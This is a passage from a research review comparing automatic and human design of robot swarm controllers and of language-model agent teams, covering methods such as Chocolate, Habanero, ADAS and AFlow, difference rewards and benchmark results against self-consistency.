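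The quality of the modules is harder to rule out as an explanation. EvoStick's neural network has only 50 numbers, while the state machines come in more than 10¹⁷ structures, so "restricted" must refer to the range of behaviour, not the number of possible controllers. But Vanilla's range is restricted to behaviours that experts have already made to work, including avoiding obstacles. Some of its advantage may come from this expertise, and separating that effect from the effect of restriction would require a comparison with a restricted set of bad modules. Ligot and colleagues describe the bias-variance explanation as a conjecture.

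### What modules leave out

Because of this restriction, the search cannot find any controller that the modules do not allow. None of Vanilla's behaviours makes a robot reverse in a circle, so Vanilla could never have found the controller that performed best in Gauci and colleagues' exhaustive search. Vanilla's robots also cannot send messages, although their hardware supports it.

Researchers have responded by adding modules. *AutoMoDe-Mate* (Mendiburu, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2022) added one for forming patterns and did better than earlier methods at tasks such as covering an area. In a doctoral thesis, Garzón Ramos (2025) extended AutoMoDe to robots that signal to one another directly or through marks in their environment.

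Each addition widens the range of tasks, but a person has to make it. Kuckling points out that if every new kind of task requires a new set of modules, the process is manual design. Hasselmann, in another doctoral thesis, tried to avoid this by combining modular design with neuro-evolution, so that the method would need less human expertise but still work on real robots.

### Giving each member its own reward

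EvoStick and AutoMoDe put the same controller into every robot, so the group's score is also the controller's score. When members have different controllers and learn separately, it isn't obvious which of them contributed to the group's success. Francesca and Birattari describe methods of this kind, in which robots continue the search while they work, each testing its own controller. The same problem arises when language-model agents with different roles train together.

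The simplest method is to reward every agent with the group score. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) explain in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* why this works badly in large groups. Suppose 100 robots collect objects, and each robot's count varies independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 2. The total then has a standard deviation of 20. If one robot finds a new method that collects one more object per run, it needs about 3,200 runs with each of the old and new methods before the difference in the total is twice its standard error. If the robot were rewarded for its own count, 32 runs with each would be enough.

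Rewarding members only for their own results can harm the group, however. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour traffic, in which drivers who each minimise their own travel time make the traffic worse for everyone. They propose a reward that removes most of the noise but keeps the group's interest. It is now usually called the difference reward:

**difference reward = group score − group score without this member**

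The second term keeps the other agents' actions unchanged. Suppose three robots have to cover two sites, and the score is the number of sites with at least one robot. Robots 1 and 2 are at site A and robot 3 is at site B.

| Robot | Site | Group score | Score without this robot | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If robot 3 moves to A, site B is empty and the group score falls from 2 to 1. Robot 3's reward also falls by 1, from 1 to 0. The subtracted term describes the group without robot 3, so it does not depend on what robot 3 does, and any change robot 3 makes to the group score changes its reward by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general rule that if a member's reward is the group score minus a term that does not depend on the member's own move, the member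 can raise its reward only by raising the group score.

The rule assumes that only one member changes its action. If all three robots are at A, each could raise both its own reward and the group score by moving to B. But if all three move at once, they leave A empty and gain nothing.

The calculation must also account for how the others react to the member. Suppose robot 1 covers site A from its entrance and keeps robot 2 out. If the calculation removes robot 1 but leaves robot 2 where it is, A is empty, so robot 1 earns a reward of 1. Yet robot 2 would have covered the site if the entrance had been free. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* uses a version of the calculation that also removes a member's effects on the others. In a simulator, a designer can do this by running the whole task again without the robot.

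A member can be useful even if its reward is 0. Robots 1 and 2 both get 0, but removing both would leave A uncovered. In a team of language-model agents, two reviewers who find the same error would get no credit for it, and training could make both worse at reviewing.

Shapley values avoid this by averaging a member's contribution over every order in which the group could have assembled. Robot 3 always adds one site, so it gets 1. Robots 1 and 2 each add a site only when they join before the other, so they get 0.5 each, and the three values add up to the group score. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes this method for training teams of language models. But an exact calculation for ten members requires scoring all 1,024 possible subgroups, compared with 11 for difference rewards.

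*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies difference rewards to language-model agents, partly to stop agents from benefiting from others' work without contributing. So far the measured benefit looks small. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), teams ranked the right answer first in 40% of cases with difference rewards and in 39% when all agents shared the credit. The difference could be chance. Difference rewards also have less noise to remove in a team of a few agents than in a swarm of 100 robots.

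### Showing the goal instead of writing a formula

All these methods need a score, and writing one takes skill. In another of Francesca and colleagues' tasks, the robots had to cover a white square and line the edge of a black circle. The score combined two distances, one from a typical point in the square to the nearest robot there, and the other from a typical point on the edge to the nearest robot there. The person who wrote it divided each distance by its value in an ideal arrangement, 0.08 and 0.06 metres respectively, and added the results. Different divisors would have changed the relative weight of the two parts. Garzón Ramos, Pagnozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic design of robot swarms under concurrent design criteria*, studied how to adapt existing methods to tasks with two criteria.

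In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) let the user demonstrate the goal instead. Their method, Demo-Cho, works out a score from a few examples of where the robots should end up. It describes each arrangement by the distances from the robots to the coloured spots and to their nearest neighbours. It scales these distances so that a robot on a spot counts as 1 and a robot half the arena's width away counts as 0.1.

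The score is a weighted sum of these values. Demo-Cho sets the weights to separate the user's examples from the arrangements its earlier controllers produced. Chocolate then designs a controller to maximise the new score. After 50 rounds, the robots' final positions should resemble the examples.

Gharbi and colleagues gave Demo-Cho five examples for each of four tasks and judged the results by each task's original score, which Demo-Cho had never used. In simulation, Demo-Cho did about as well as Chocolate and EvoStick, which had optimised that score directly. But it used 500,000 simulations, compared with 10,000 for the other methods, so the comparison shows that the approach works but not that it is efficient.

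The learned scores do not always match what the user had in mind. In one task, the robots had to spread out while avoiding three black areas. Demo-Cho learned a score that rewarded robots for being close to those areas, with the most weight on the closest robot. The robots still spread out well in most runs, probably because staying near three separate places spreads them out. If the black areas were side by side, the same score might draw the robots together next to them.

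Such demonstrations can express only final positions, and nobody yet knows how many examples a user has to give. *How Swarms Differ* (2026) cites a follow-up by Szpirer, Garzón Ramos and Birattari that extends the approach to missions with several parts.

### Describing the goal in plain language

Users can also describe what they want in words. In *CommandSwarm*, by Majeed and Majid (2026), a language model turns a spoken or written command into a behaviour tree. A safety filter first rejects dangerous commands. The model then receives a list of permitted actions and conditions, and a conventional program checks the resulting tree. If the tree has the wrong format or contains anything not on the list, the robots do not run it.

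Majeed and Majid trained a small open-weight model on 2,063 artificial examples and tested it on 50 new commands. The share of trees that passed the check rose from 0% to 72% when the prompt contained no examples, and from 94% to 98% when it contained two. Larger, more recent models would probably need less help with the format.

A tree can pass the check without doing what the user asked. If the command was to turn red at the target, a tree that turns the robots green would pass, as long as both colours were on the list. Majeed and Majid also compared the wording of the trees with reference answers, but they did not measure whether simulated robots completed the tasks or test the safety filter separately. Many of their commands, such as finding a target and stopping there, describe what each robot should do, so the model only has to translate them, rather than work out individual behaviour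 from a collective goal.

*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) tests robot group behaviours that a language model programs from users' instructions. Users demonstrate a hand gesture and describe what the group should do in response, such as form a circle or squeeze through a gap. The model writes state machines and the code inside them. Software compiles the code before accepting it and returns faulty code to the model for correction. The user can then watch the behaviour in a simulator and ask for changes. The model is not used once the robots are in operation.

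Nazzari and colleagues ran 270 trials with three language models, using 15 behaviours that they had also programmed by hand. A trial succeeded if the robots' target positions were close enough to those of the hand-written version, and 91.4% of trials did. Of the 23 failures, 17 occurred when the group had to form a new shape. For these shapes, the success rate was 92% with detailed descriptions but 69% with less detailed ones, which leave more of the user's intent for the model to infer.

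In a separate demonstration, an operator asked for two new gestures and noticed that both had the same effect. The code was valid, so no automatic check would have caught the mistake. The operator described it in ordinary language, and the model corrected one line in 25 seconds. Nazzari and colleagues' robots depend on a central computer that tracks their positions and sends them commands, so the model could write code for the whole formation. Extending the method to robots that coordinate only with their neighbours is future work, and it would bring back the global-to-local problem.

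## Robot experiments comparing automatic and human design

Search methods score controllers only in simulation, so researchers also run the finished controllers on physical swarms. In 2015, Francesca and colleagues published the first controlled experiment in which an automatic method outperformed human designers of robot swarms. Later comparisons have mostly copied their procedure.

### The Chocolate studies of 2015

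Five doctoral students, each with about two years' experience in swarm robotics, first invented one task apiece for 20 e-puck robots. They did not know which design methods the experiment would compare. The arena and the two-minute time limit were fixed, but the students could add up to three black or white patches, up to five obstacles and a lamp outside the south wall.

Each student then solved two tasks set by others. For one, they could write any C++ program and reuse their own old code. For the other, they could only assemble Vanilla's 12 modules into a state machine, under the same limits as Vanilla's algorithm. They had four hours per task and could watch simulations but not test on the robots. Vanilla and the neural-network method EvoStick each had 200,000 simulations per task, and nobody adapted either method to the tasks.

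Every method produced one program per task, and each program ran ten times on the robots. The team loaded the programs without changes. They shuffled the order of the runs so that fading batteries would not put any one method at a disadvantage. A ceiling camera tracked the robots, and software computed the scores.

The first study took 200 runs. Overall, the designers restricted to modules came first and Vanilla second, and both did significantly better than EvoStick and the unrestricted designers. The same five people therefore did better with 12 simple modules than with a full programming language, which surprised them. Their unrestricted programs also lost more performance between simulation and reality, so the reality gap affects human designs as well as automatic ones. Francesca and colleagues explain this by the bias-variance trade-off, but another factor may be that unrestricted designers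 had to write or find working obstacle avoidance within the four hours.

Francesca and colleagues then created Chocolate by replacing Vanilla's search algorithm, and ran a second study of 150 runs on the same tasks. This time Chocolate came first overall, performing significantly better than both the restricted designers and Vanilla.

| Task | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Gather in a narrow shelter | Restricted designer and Vanilla ahead of free designer and EvoStick | Chocolate first, restricted designer second, Vanilla third, all significantly apart |
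| Form a connected network over as much floor as possible | Restricted designer and EvoStick ahead; free designer significantly behind Vanilla | Chocolate and restricted designer level; Vanilla significantly worse |
| Spread out but avoid three black areas | All within a few centimetres | All within two centimetres |
| Cover a white square and line a black circle | EvoStick significantly worse; the others level | Chocolate best, but significantly so only against Vanilla |
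| Gather on a black spot | Vanilla slightly ahead of both designers, significantly ahead of EvoStick | Chocolate and Vanilla significantly ahead of restricted designer |

Chocolate was never tested against EvoStick or the free designers. The claim that it also outperforms people who can write any program is inferred from the two studies. In the first, the restricted designers beat the free designers, and in the second, Chocolate beat the restricted designers.

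The second study reused the programs that Vanilla and the restricted designers had produced for the first. Francesca and colleagues tested them again because the robots had aged, their firmware had changed and the arena was in a different place. In the first study, Vanilla's program for the shelter had performed satisfactorily on the robots compared with simulation, but in the second it did significantly worse on the robots than in simulation. The size of the reality gap can evidently depend on the state of the equipment as well as on the design method.

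### How much five designers can tell us

Each result in the table compares one person's program with one program from an algorithm. Ten runs are enough to show how a program copes with different starting positions, but they give little evidence of how well another designer, or the same one on another day, would have done. If we count each task once, Chocolate beat the restricted designers on three tasks and drew on two. If both were equally likely to win, Chocolate would win all three of the tasks that weren't draws one time in eight. Francesca and colleagues' statistical test counts individual runs, so its result is firm for these particular programs but much less so for human designers in general.

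All five students worked at IRIDIA, the laboratory that developed AutoMoDe, and coauthored the paper. Francesca and colleagues listed them as authors for accountability and credit. There is no sign that any of them held back, and it helps that they set the tasks before they knew the methods. Still, the comparison would have been more convincing with designers who had no stake in the result. Francesca and colleagues also say that the five do not represent swarm robotics experts as a whole.

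The tasks were also less varied than their independent origin suggests. The students could use black and white patches and a lamp, which are the features that Vanilla's modules detect. This was fair to all the methods, since every program had the same sensors, but it made the modules likely to suit whatever task a student devised.

### Neural networks on real robots

EvoStick is among the simplest neuro-evolution methods, so a researcher in that field could object that a better algorithm would have beaten the modules. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested this objection in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, using EvoStick and eight other methods. Four were versions of CMA-ES and xNES, which adjust the size and direction of their random changes during the search. The other four were versions of NEAT, which evolves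 the structure of the network as well as its weights.

Hasselmann and colleagues tested 20 e-pucks on five missions: gathering on either of two black spots, moving to a home area, foraging, entering a shelter, and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each neural-network method designed ten controllers per mission, for a total of 450 networks. They also tested Chocolate and a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns by a random amount.

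In simulation, the nine neuro-evolutionary methods did about as well as Chocolate, and sometimes better. On the real robots, their performance fell to only marginally better than the random walk, and the small differences among them disappeared. Chocolate's performance also fell, but by much less, and it was significantly better than all nine. The advanced algorithms had no practical advantage over EvoStick even in simulation, so better search would not have solved the problem.

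Videos and tracking data suggested two causes. First, the simulated robots slid along walls and past one another, but the real ones got stuck, probably because the simulator did not model friction accurately enough. The real robots therefore formed clusters, mostly against the walls. Second, real robots differ slightly in their motors and sensors, so while the simulated robots moved in orderly circles, some of the real ones followed squashed, irregular paths, and the group lost its formation. Both problems got worse where robots crowded together.

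Hasselmann and colleagues argue that the simulator was reasonably faithful because the random walk scored about the same in simulation and reality. But a robot on a random walk turns away when it meets a wall, so it is a poor test of how accurately the simulator models robots that keep pushing against one. The researchers also see the results as support for the bias-variance explanation, but Chocolate's ready-made obstacle avoidance could also account for much of its advantage.

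Hasselmann and colleagues recommend limiting how closely evolution can fit the simulator, for example by stopping it early. They don't consider it a general solution to correct the friction in the simulator and evolve the networks again, because the correction might help only with these missions and robots, and a method that needs it is no longer fully automatic.

### Moving a program to a different robot

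If a design method fits its programs too closely to one simulated robot, the programs should also do badly on another robot. Birattari and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three e-pucks and three Mercators, which are about three times as large. The two robot types have equivalent sensors, with speeds and sensor ranges roughly in proportion to their size. Chocolate and EvoStick each designed ten programs for every combination of robot type and mission, 120 in all. The missions were gathering, foraging and exploring a grid.

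In simulation, EvoStick's programs did better than Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for. When the researchers moved the programs to the other simulated robot, Chocolate's did better, and EvoStick's performance dropped significantly more. Because both robots were simulated, inaccurate friction cannot fully explain EvoStick's difficulties. On the physical robots, both methods lost performance in the move, and Chocolate again lost less.

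Running the design method again for the new robot worked better than transferring a finished program to it. This is a practical option when replacing a fleet, since another run takes only computing time. Unexpectedly, EvoStick did better on real Mercators than on the real e-pucks it was developed for, so the reality gap also varies with the robot. Birattari and colleagues call the study preliminary, and a group of three robots is very small for a swarm.

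### Tasks that require communication

People have done best against the algorithms in missions where robots had to develop a signal. In *AutoMoDe-Cedrata*, Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2022) gave simulated robots six signals with no fixed meaning. Their method, Cedrata, uses Chocolate's search algorithm to build behaviour trees, with modules for sending a signal, reacting to one and moving towards its sender. For each mission, four people built behaviour trees by hand with the same modules. They knew swarm robotics but had never used behaviour trees before.

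In the first mission, the robots had to gather in an area that they could not perceive, apart from a black spot in the middle. All four designers had robots on the spot call the others. Cedrata produced ten trees at each of four search budgets, and few of them used signals:

| Simulations allowed | Trees that used signals |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 0 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 of 10 |
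| 200,000 | 4 of 10 |

The successful trees performed about as well as the human designs. Kuckling and colleagues also tried two evolutionary algorithms with 200,000 simulations each, and neither produced a tree that used signals.

In the second mission, the robots had to find a white spot and then all stop as soon as possible. The human designs scored best. Their robots relayed a signal to one another once the spot was found. None of the automatic designs used signals at any budget. Their robots spread out, so that one of them would probably cross the spot, and then slowed down. The score counted a robot as stopped if it moved no more than five millimetres in a tenth of a second, so a robot moving at almost a third of its top speed could still count as stopped.

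Kuckling and colleagues think the algorithms struggled because communication requires robots both to send signals and to react to them, and neither behavior helps without the other. In Cedrata, sending also stops the robot's wheels, so a signal that no robot reacts to may even lower the score. A person can design both behaviors together, but a search that keeps whatever scores well is unlikely to keep either one alone.

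In this comparison, Kuckling and colleagues tested the designs in "pseudo-reality", a simulation with different amounts of sensor and motor noise, rather than on physical robots. Performance fell only slightly, but this is weak evidence that the trees would work on real robots. By far the largest change was to the noise in the light sensors, and Cedrata's controllers have no access to light readings, as Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2021) indicate in supplementary material. Wheel noise rose from 0.05 to 0.15, and noise in the sensor for neighbouring robots rose only from 0.85 to 0.90.

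Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, tested a different kind of communication on eight real e-pucks. The robots could leave marks for one another, as ants do with pheromones, by shining ultraviolet light on a coated floor, which turned magenta and faded back to white in about 50 seconds. Salman and colleagues compared their method, Habanero, with a neuro-evolutionary method, a random walk and ten human designers, who ranged from bachelor's students to postdoctoral researchers. The designers used Habanero's modules and had four hours per mission.

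This was a better test than the one in 2015, because each mission had ten programs from ten people instead of one from a single designer. In simulation, the human designs were as good as Habanero's on all four missions. On the robots, Habanero was significantly better on three and level on the fourth:

- When the robots had to gather anywhere, the human designs laid trails continuously, and the real robots got trapped in separate patches of their own marks. Habanero's robots laid trails only now and then, which left a few isolated spots to gather at.
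- When the robots had to choose the better of two coloured regions and stay after the lights went out, both kinds of design found the right region. Only Habanero's robots used trails well enough to stay near it.
- When the robots had to pass through a narrow gate to reach a meeting point, the human designs mostly got them there but did not always keep them there in the dark.
- When the robots had to stop at a light signal that some of them could not see, both used trails to pass on the message.

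The human designers had the same modules and limits as Habanero, yet their programs lost more performance across the reality gap. Restricting the modules therefore does not fully explain how well a design transfers to real robots. How the modules are combined must matter too, though Salman and colleagues say their experiment cannot determine which choices made the difference.

The neuro-evolutionary method did worse than the random walk at the meeting point. The robots it evolved followed the walls to the gate, and the real ones got stuck. The method's robots also did poorly at stopping on the signal, because they had evolved to reach the walls and halt around the time the signal usually came, whether or not it had.

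Habanero learned to communicate while Cedrata mostly failed to, probably because of how their modules work. In Cedrata, sending is a separate action that the search has to add. In Habanero, each of the seven behaviours has a setting for no trail, a thin trail or a thick one. If the search picks these settings with equal probability, eight out of nine machines with two behaviours will already lay a trail in at least one of them, so the search only has to find a useful reaction. The person who wrote the modules chose to build trail-laying into the behaviours, and that choice may have mattered more than the search algorithm.

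In another simulated experiment, the human designers were the ones who overlooked the signals. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (Garzón Ramos and Birattari, 2024), five "shepherd" robots had to gather, scatter or herd ten "sheep". The sheep followed one of three programs, which made them approach a shepherd that displayed magenta, flee from one that displayed cyan, or do both. Neither the algorithms nor the three human designers could see these programs. Sheep could see colours 40 centimetres away, but reacted to a shepherd's mere presence only within three centimetres.

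A modular method and a neuro-evolutionary one both did significantly better than the human designers across the nine combinations of mission and sheep. As in Habanero, every behaviour in the modular method could also display a colour. The algorithms used the colours, for example by making cyan shepherds circle near the walls to drive the sheep together, while the designers mostly relied on moving close to the sheep. Trying 100,000 simulations is a good way to discover how an unfamiliar robot reacts. The two automatic methods did equally well, but this is little evidence of how neural networks would do on real robots, because neural networks had also looked competitive in simulation in 2021.

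### What a ranking leaves out

These experiments can rank methods for a particular robot, arena, set of missions and design budget, but a ranking does not show how large or important the differences are. When robots had to spread out in the Chocolate studies, the methods differed by less than half the width of a robot, which would rarely matter in practice.

Averages and ranks can also hide rare or severe failures. On the task with the white square and the black circle, four of EvoStick's ten runs in 2015 left the square or the circle's edge empty. Francesca and colleagues gave such runs an arbitrarily bad score, but a rank-based test gives the last-place run the same rank whether the robots did slightly worse than the others or failed altogether.

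Running one program ten times also reveals different problems from running ten programs once each. Suppose a method produces a good program 70% of the time and a useless one otherwise. Researchers who test a single program will probably get ten good runs and miss the problem. If they instead run ten programs once each, they will see about three failures, but they cannot tell whether those programs always fail or failed by chance. The 2015 studies took the first approach, and Hasselmann and colleagues and Salman and colleagues took the second. Neither approach can establish how badly a given program might behave in the worst case.

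The physical robots worked indoors on prepared floors, with no people or unfamiliar machines around them, and each run took two or three minutes. A method that ranks first under these conditions may not rank first outdoors or on a job that lasts all day. Researchers are gradually adding harder missions. According to Advanced Science News' *Autonomous robot swarms come together to perform a variety of missions*, Garzón Ramos and others have since designed swarms that carry out several tasks in sequence.

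All of these comparisons also come from IRIDIA, which developed the modular methods that usually performed best. The EU-funded DEMIURGE project supported much of the work, and its final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, lists several design frameworks that the laboratory has released as open source. Other groups could therefore repeat the experiments with their own robots and designers. Results from a laboratory that favours neuro-evolution would be especially useful.

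### The case for evolution with human help

Researchers can also use neuro-evolution semi-automatically, adjusting the method to each task. Hasselmann and colleagues acknowledge that such work has tackled more complex missions than fully automatic design currently can. They cite *Evolution of self-organized task specialization in robot swarms* (Eliseo Ferrante and others, 2015), in which robots had to bring objects down a slope. The robots evolved to divide the labour, with some dropping the objects from the top and others collecting them at the bottom.

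Neural networks can also control real swarms. In *Evolution of collective behaviors for a real swarm of aquatic surface robots* (2016), Miguel Duarte and colleagues evolved controllers in simulation for up to ten small boats, then tested them on open water. The boats gathered, dispersed, returned to a given point and monitored an area about as well as in simulation. They had GPS and plenty of room, so they didn't face the walls and crowding that caused the e-pucks so much trouble.

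Hasselmann and colleagues' results are therefore a poor guide to what neuro-evolution can achieve with an expert's help, though they show what a user can expect from the standard methods without it. Having an expert write modules is worthwhile if the same modules serve for many tasks, as Chocolate's have. For a single difficult task, an expert might do better to work on the simulator and the score. To find out, researchers would have to give both approaches the same number of expert hours, including those spent writing modules, and test the results on the same robots.

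## Benchmark tests of automatically designed and expert-designed agent teams

Teams of language-model agents are much easier to test than robot swarms, which need their batteries charged and the floor cleared between runs. Developers give a team a benchmark, a set of problems with known answers, and count how many it solves. An algorithm can use the same count as its objective function. In workflow search, the algorithm proposes a team, tests it on sample problems, and revises its roles, prompts and connections.

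In the robot experiments, Chocolate did better than people who assembled the same modules by hand. The evidence for automatic design is weaker for language-model teams, partly because researchers have begun to compare them with self-consistency, a much simpler method of asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

### How workflow search builds a team

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a language model write new agent systems as Python programs. Other researchers usually call the method ADAS. A program can combine prompts, tools and model calls in any way, so ADAS, unlike Chocolate, is not limited to a fixed set of modules.

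ADAS keeps an archive of designs and their scores, which normally starts with well-known designs by people. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The language model that does the designing, called the meta agent, reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes a program for it.
2. The meta agent reviews the program twice to make sure the idea is new.
3. The program attempts a small set of validation problems. If it crashes, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it.
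4. The program goes into the archive with its score, even if the score is poor.

Keeping poor designs can lead to better ones later. Hu and colleagues ran 25 iterations on puzzles from ARC, which require the solver to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The best agent used an elaborate feedback system built from three ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, which had not done especially well at first. According to *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), two other systems, AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong, use the same loop of sampling, evaluating and iterating.

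The search in *AFlow* (2024) has more to start from because the language model receives ready-made building blocks called operators. *A²Flow* (2025) lists reviewing an answer, revising it and combining several answers as examples of operators. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to decide which moves to explore further. Each workflow is a point in a tree, and each edit adds a branch.

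Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, ran AFlow on logic puzzles. One round of their search works like this:

1. **Selection.** AFlow picks one of the four best workflows so far at random. A higher score improves a workflow's chances, but each of the four has at least a 5% chance.
2. **Expansion.** A language model reads the chosen workflow's code and past scores and proposes an edit. If three agents solve a Sudoku separately and a fourth combines their answers, for example, the edit might add a step that checks the combined grid against the original puzzle.
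3. **Evaluation.** The new workflow attempts 20 puzzles.
4. **Backpropagation.** AFlow records the score and the cost in the tree, where later rounds can use them.

After 20 rounds, AFlow normally returns the highest-scoring workflow and discards the rest. Progress is uneven. In one search on navigation puzzles, the score reached 0.90 in round 16, but four of the last five rounds scored 0.75 or less. A 20-round search in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) cost about $44 and produced a program that drafts an answer, refines it and checks that it includes the essential tools.

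ADAS and AFlow produce one team for a whole class of problems, while two newer methods choose a team for each query. In MaAS, by Guibin Zhang and others, a controller picks operators in up to four layers and can stop early, so an easy question might get one direct answer while a hard one gets several attempts and a vote. Training rewards the controller for correct answers and penalises it for cost. In MAS-Orchestra, by Zixuan Ke and others, the orchestrator is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It delegates each query to sub-agents that reason once, vote, criticise and retry, or debate.

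### Large gains over standard designs

Hu and colleagues compared ADAS with five standard human-designed agents, including self-consistency and a debate between models. The agents ADAS found scored 13.6 points higher on a reading test and 14.4 points higher on a mathematics test. Agents designed for one mathematics test also scored 25.9 and 13.2 points higher on two others, so the search had not simply fitted them to the problems it used.

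However, the standard designs were general-purpose, while the search had adapted its agents to a particular kind of problem. The gains show that automatic adaptation can help, but they are weak evidence of how ADAS would do against an expert who spent the same effort on the same problem.

Another weakness of the ARC result is that its selection method rewards luck. According to *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Hu and colleagues said they had run every agent from the search on the test questions and reported the best one. If 25 equally good agents each had a 50% chance of answering any of 60 questions correctly, and each took the test once, the best would score about 63% on average. Hu and colleagues ran each agent five times, which would lower that figure to about 56% if all the answers were independent. Researchers can avoid this problem by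 choosing the agent by its validation score and testing only that one.

### Six automatic methods against a majority vote

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra, along with DyLAN and MAS-Zero, which need no earlier search. DyLAN has four agents with different roles answer in rounds and keeps the most useful agents. MAS-Zero designs several teams for each problem, and a verifier picks one of their answers. Four of the paper's ten authors had helped to develop MAS-Orchestra, so they had no obvious interest in making such systems look bad.

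The baseline was self-consistency with five answers. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and most results are averages of three runs. The table compares the baseline with whichever automatic method scored highest when all of them used GPT-5.

| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Highest-scoring automatic method |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.4% for $46 | MaAS, 87.0% for $39 |
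| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 33.9% for $116 | MAS-Zero, 38.2% for $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (bugs in real software) | 57.1% for $286 | DyLAN, 56.0% for $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) | 83.9% for $67 | MaAS, 81.6% for $126 |

The only clear gain was on HLE-Maths, where MAS-Zero solved about seven more of the 168 problems at 11 times the cost. MAS-Orchestra was better value, scoring 37.6% for $147. With GPT-4o, the automatic methods gave no consistent gains. Voting among GPT-5 answers also beat the most elaborate GPT-4o teams, using less than half as many tokens. A better model is probably worth trying before a more complicated team.

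The comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues favours the baseline, self-consistency, in two ways. They measured self-consistency alongside each of the systems and report its best score, which matters where the gap is a point or less. They also include the search for a team in each system's cost. ADAS and AFlow search only once, so if a company used the finished team on a million questions, the search would add little to the cost of each. MAS-Zero has to design new teams for every question, so its cost per question would not fall with use. With GPT-4o on BrowseComp-Plus, MAS-Zero cost about 20 times as much as self-consistency and was less accurate.

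The claim that self-consistency is consistently better is also a little too strong. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, DyLAN scored 87.3% on GPQA-Diamond for $57, while self-consistency scored 83.1% for $87. This result comes from a single run and a difference of seven questions out of 166, but it goes against the general pattern on both accuracy and cost.

Jwalapuram and colleagues found that seven of 14 final AFlow workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers by vote, an existing method called self-consistency. Four of the seven scored below the baseline, perhaps because they took three answers instead of five.

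Other methods had more complicated structures but made little use of them:

- DyLAN's agents agreed unanimously straight away in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, four identical "assistants" did as well as a team with specialist roles.
- MAS-Zero's verifier preferred whatever it read first. It chose answers from the later, specially designed teams less than 15% of the time.
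- MAS-Orchestra never delegated a question to self-consistency. It used debate more often on GPQA-Diamond than on the harder HLE-Maths.

MaAS mostly made single direct calls on BrowseComp-Plus. This looks like a sensible choice, although Jwalapuram and colleagues count it as a failure to learn. With one reasoned answer per question, GPT-5 scored 83.3% on that benchmark for $13. Adding four more answers and a vote raised the score by only 0.6 points, at five times the price.

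### An expert team on a task made for teams

One possible defence of the automatic methods is that the problems in these benchmarks cannot be divided among a team. Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore wrote 588 financial problems with separable parts. Each contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The solver must find the days on which each investor could have made one more trade and still reached a profit target, and then name the investor with the earliest or latest such day.

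They also designed a team by hand. One agent turns the problem into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, a second agent extracts the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations. An ordinary Python program starts these agents, runs the investors in parallel and makes the final comparison. The table gives the results with GPT-5.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
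|---|---|---|
| One answer | 48.5% | $147 |
| Self-consistency | 57.0% | $478 |
| ADAS | 20.2% | $427 |
| AFlow | 56.9% | $901 |
| DyLAN | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 63.0% | $910 |
| Expert-designed team | 96.5% | $555 |

This is a much larger lead than any automatic method achieved, but it doesn't show that experts generally design better teams. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote the problems and also designed the team. They knew exactly which steps produced the right answer, because their own software used similar steps to generate the answer key. An expert designing a team for a client will rarely know the task so well.

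The automatic methods also ran under tight limits. They had only 16 validation problems, so the score of a team that solves half of them would typically vary by 12 or 13 points by chance, which is too much to tell a good edit from a bad one. AFlow could use only three operators, and ADAS ran for ten iterations, instead of the usual 30, to save money. A longer search with more examples might have found a design closer to the expert's.

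It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from having several agents. The expert team uses ordinary code for coordination and the final comparison, and code can reliably keep track of six investors. Jwalapuram and colleagues did not test a single agent with the same code, so much of the improvement may have come from the code. But the code was not enough by itself. With GPT-4o, the expert team scored 22.6% and self-consistency 22.1%, because the model kept making mistakes in finding the data and calculating.

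The experiment establishes that a far better team existed and that six automatic methods, run roughly as their developers recommend, failed to find it. One team on one task is too little evidence to estimate how often an expert would find such a team.

### What 28,568 workflows have in common

AFlow normally discards most of the teams it tries. Cadet and colleagues kept all of them from 1,701 searches on 26 kinds of logic puzzle, which gave them 28,568 working teams. GPT-5.4 proposed edits to the teams, and two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, solved the puzzles. Each team could make at most 20 model calls and could not use tools.

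The search built these workflows from six operators. In a "star", several workers solve the puzzle separately, and an aggregator reads their answers and writes its own. In a debate, the workers read each other's proposals and revise their own. With shared memory, the workers take turns adding to one document. The other three are a chain of steps and two versions with a coordinator or moderator.

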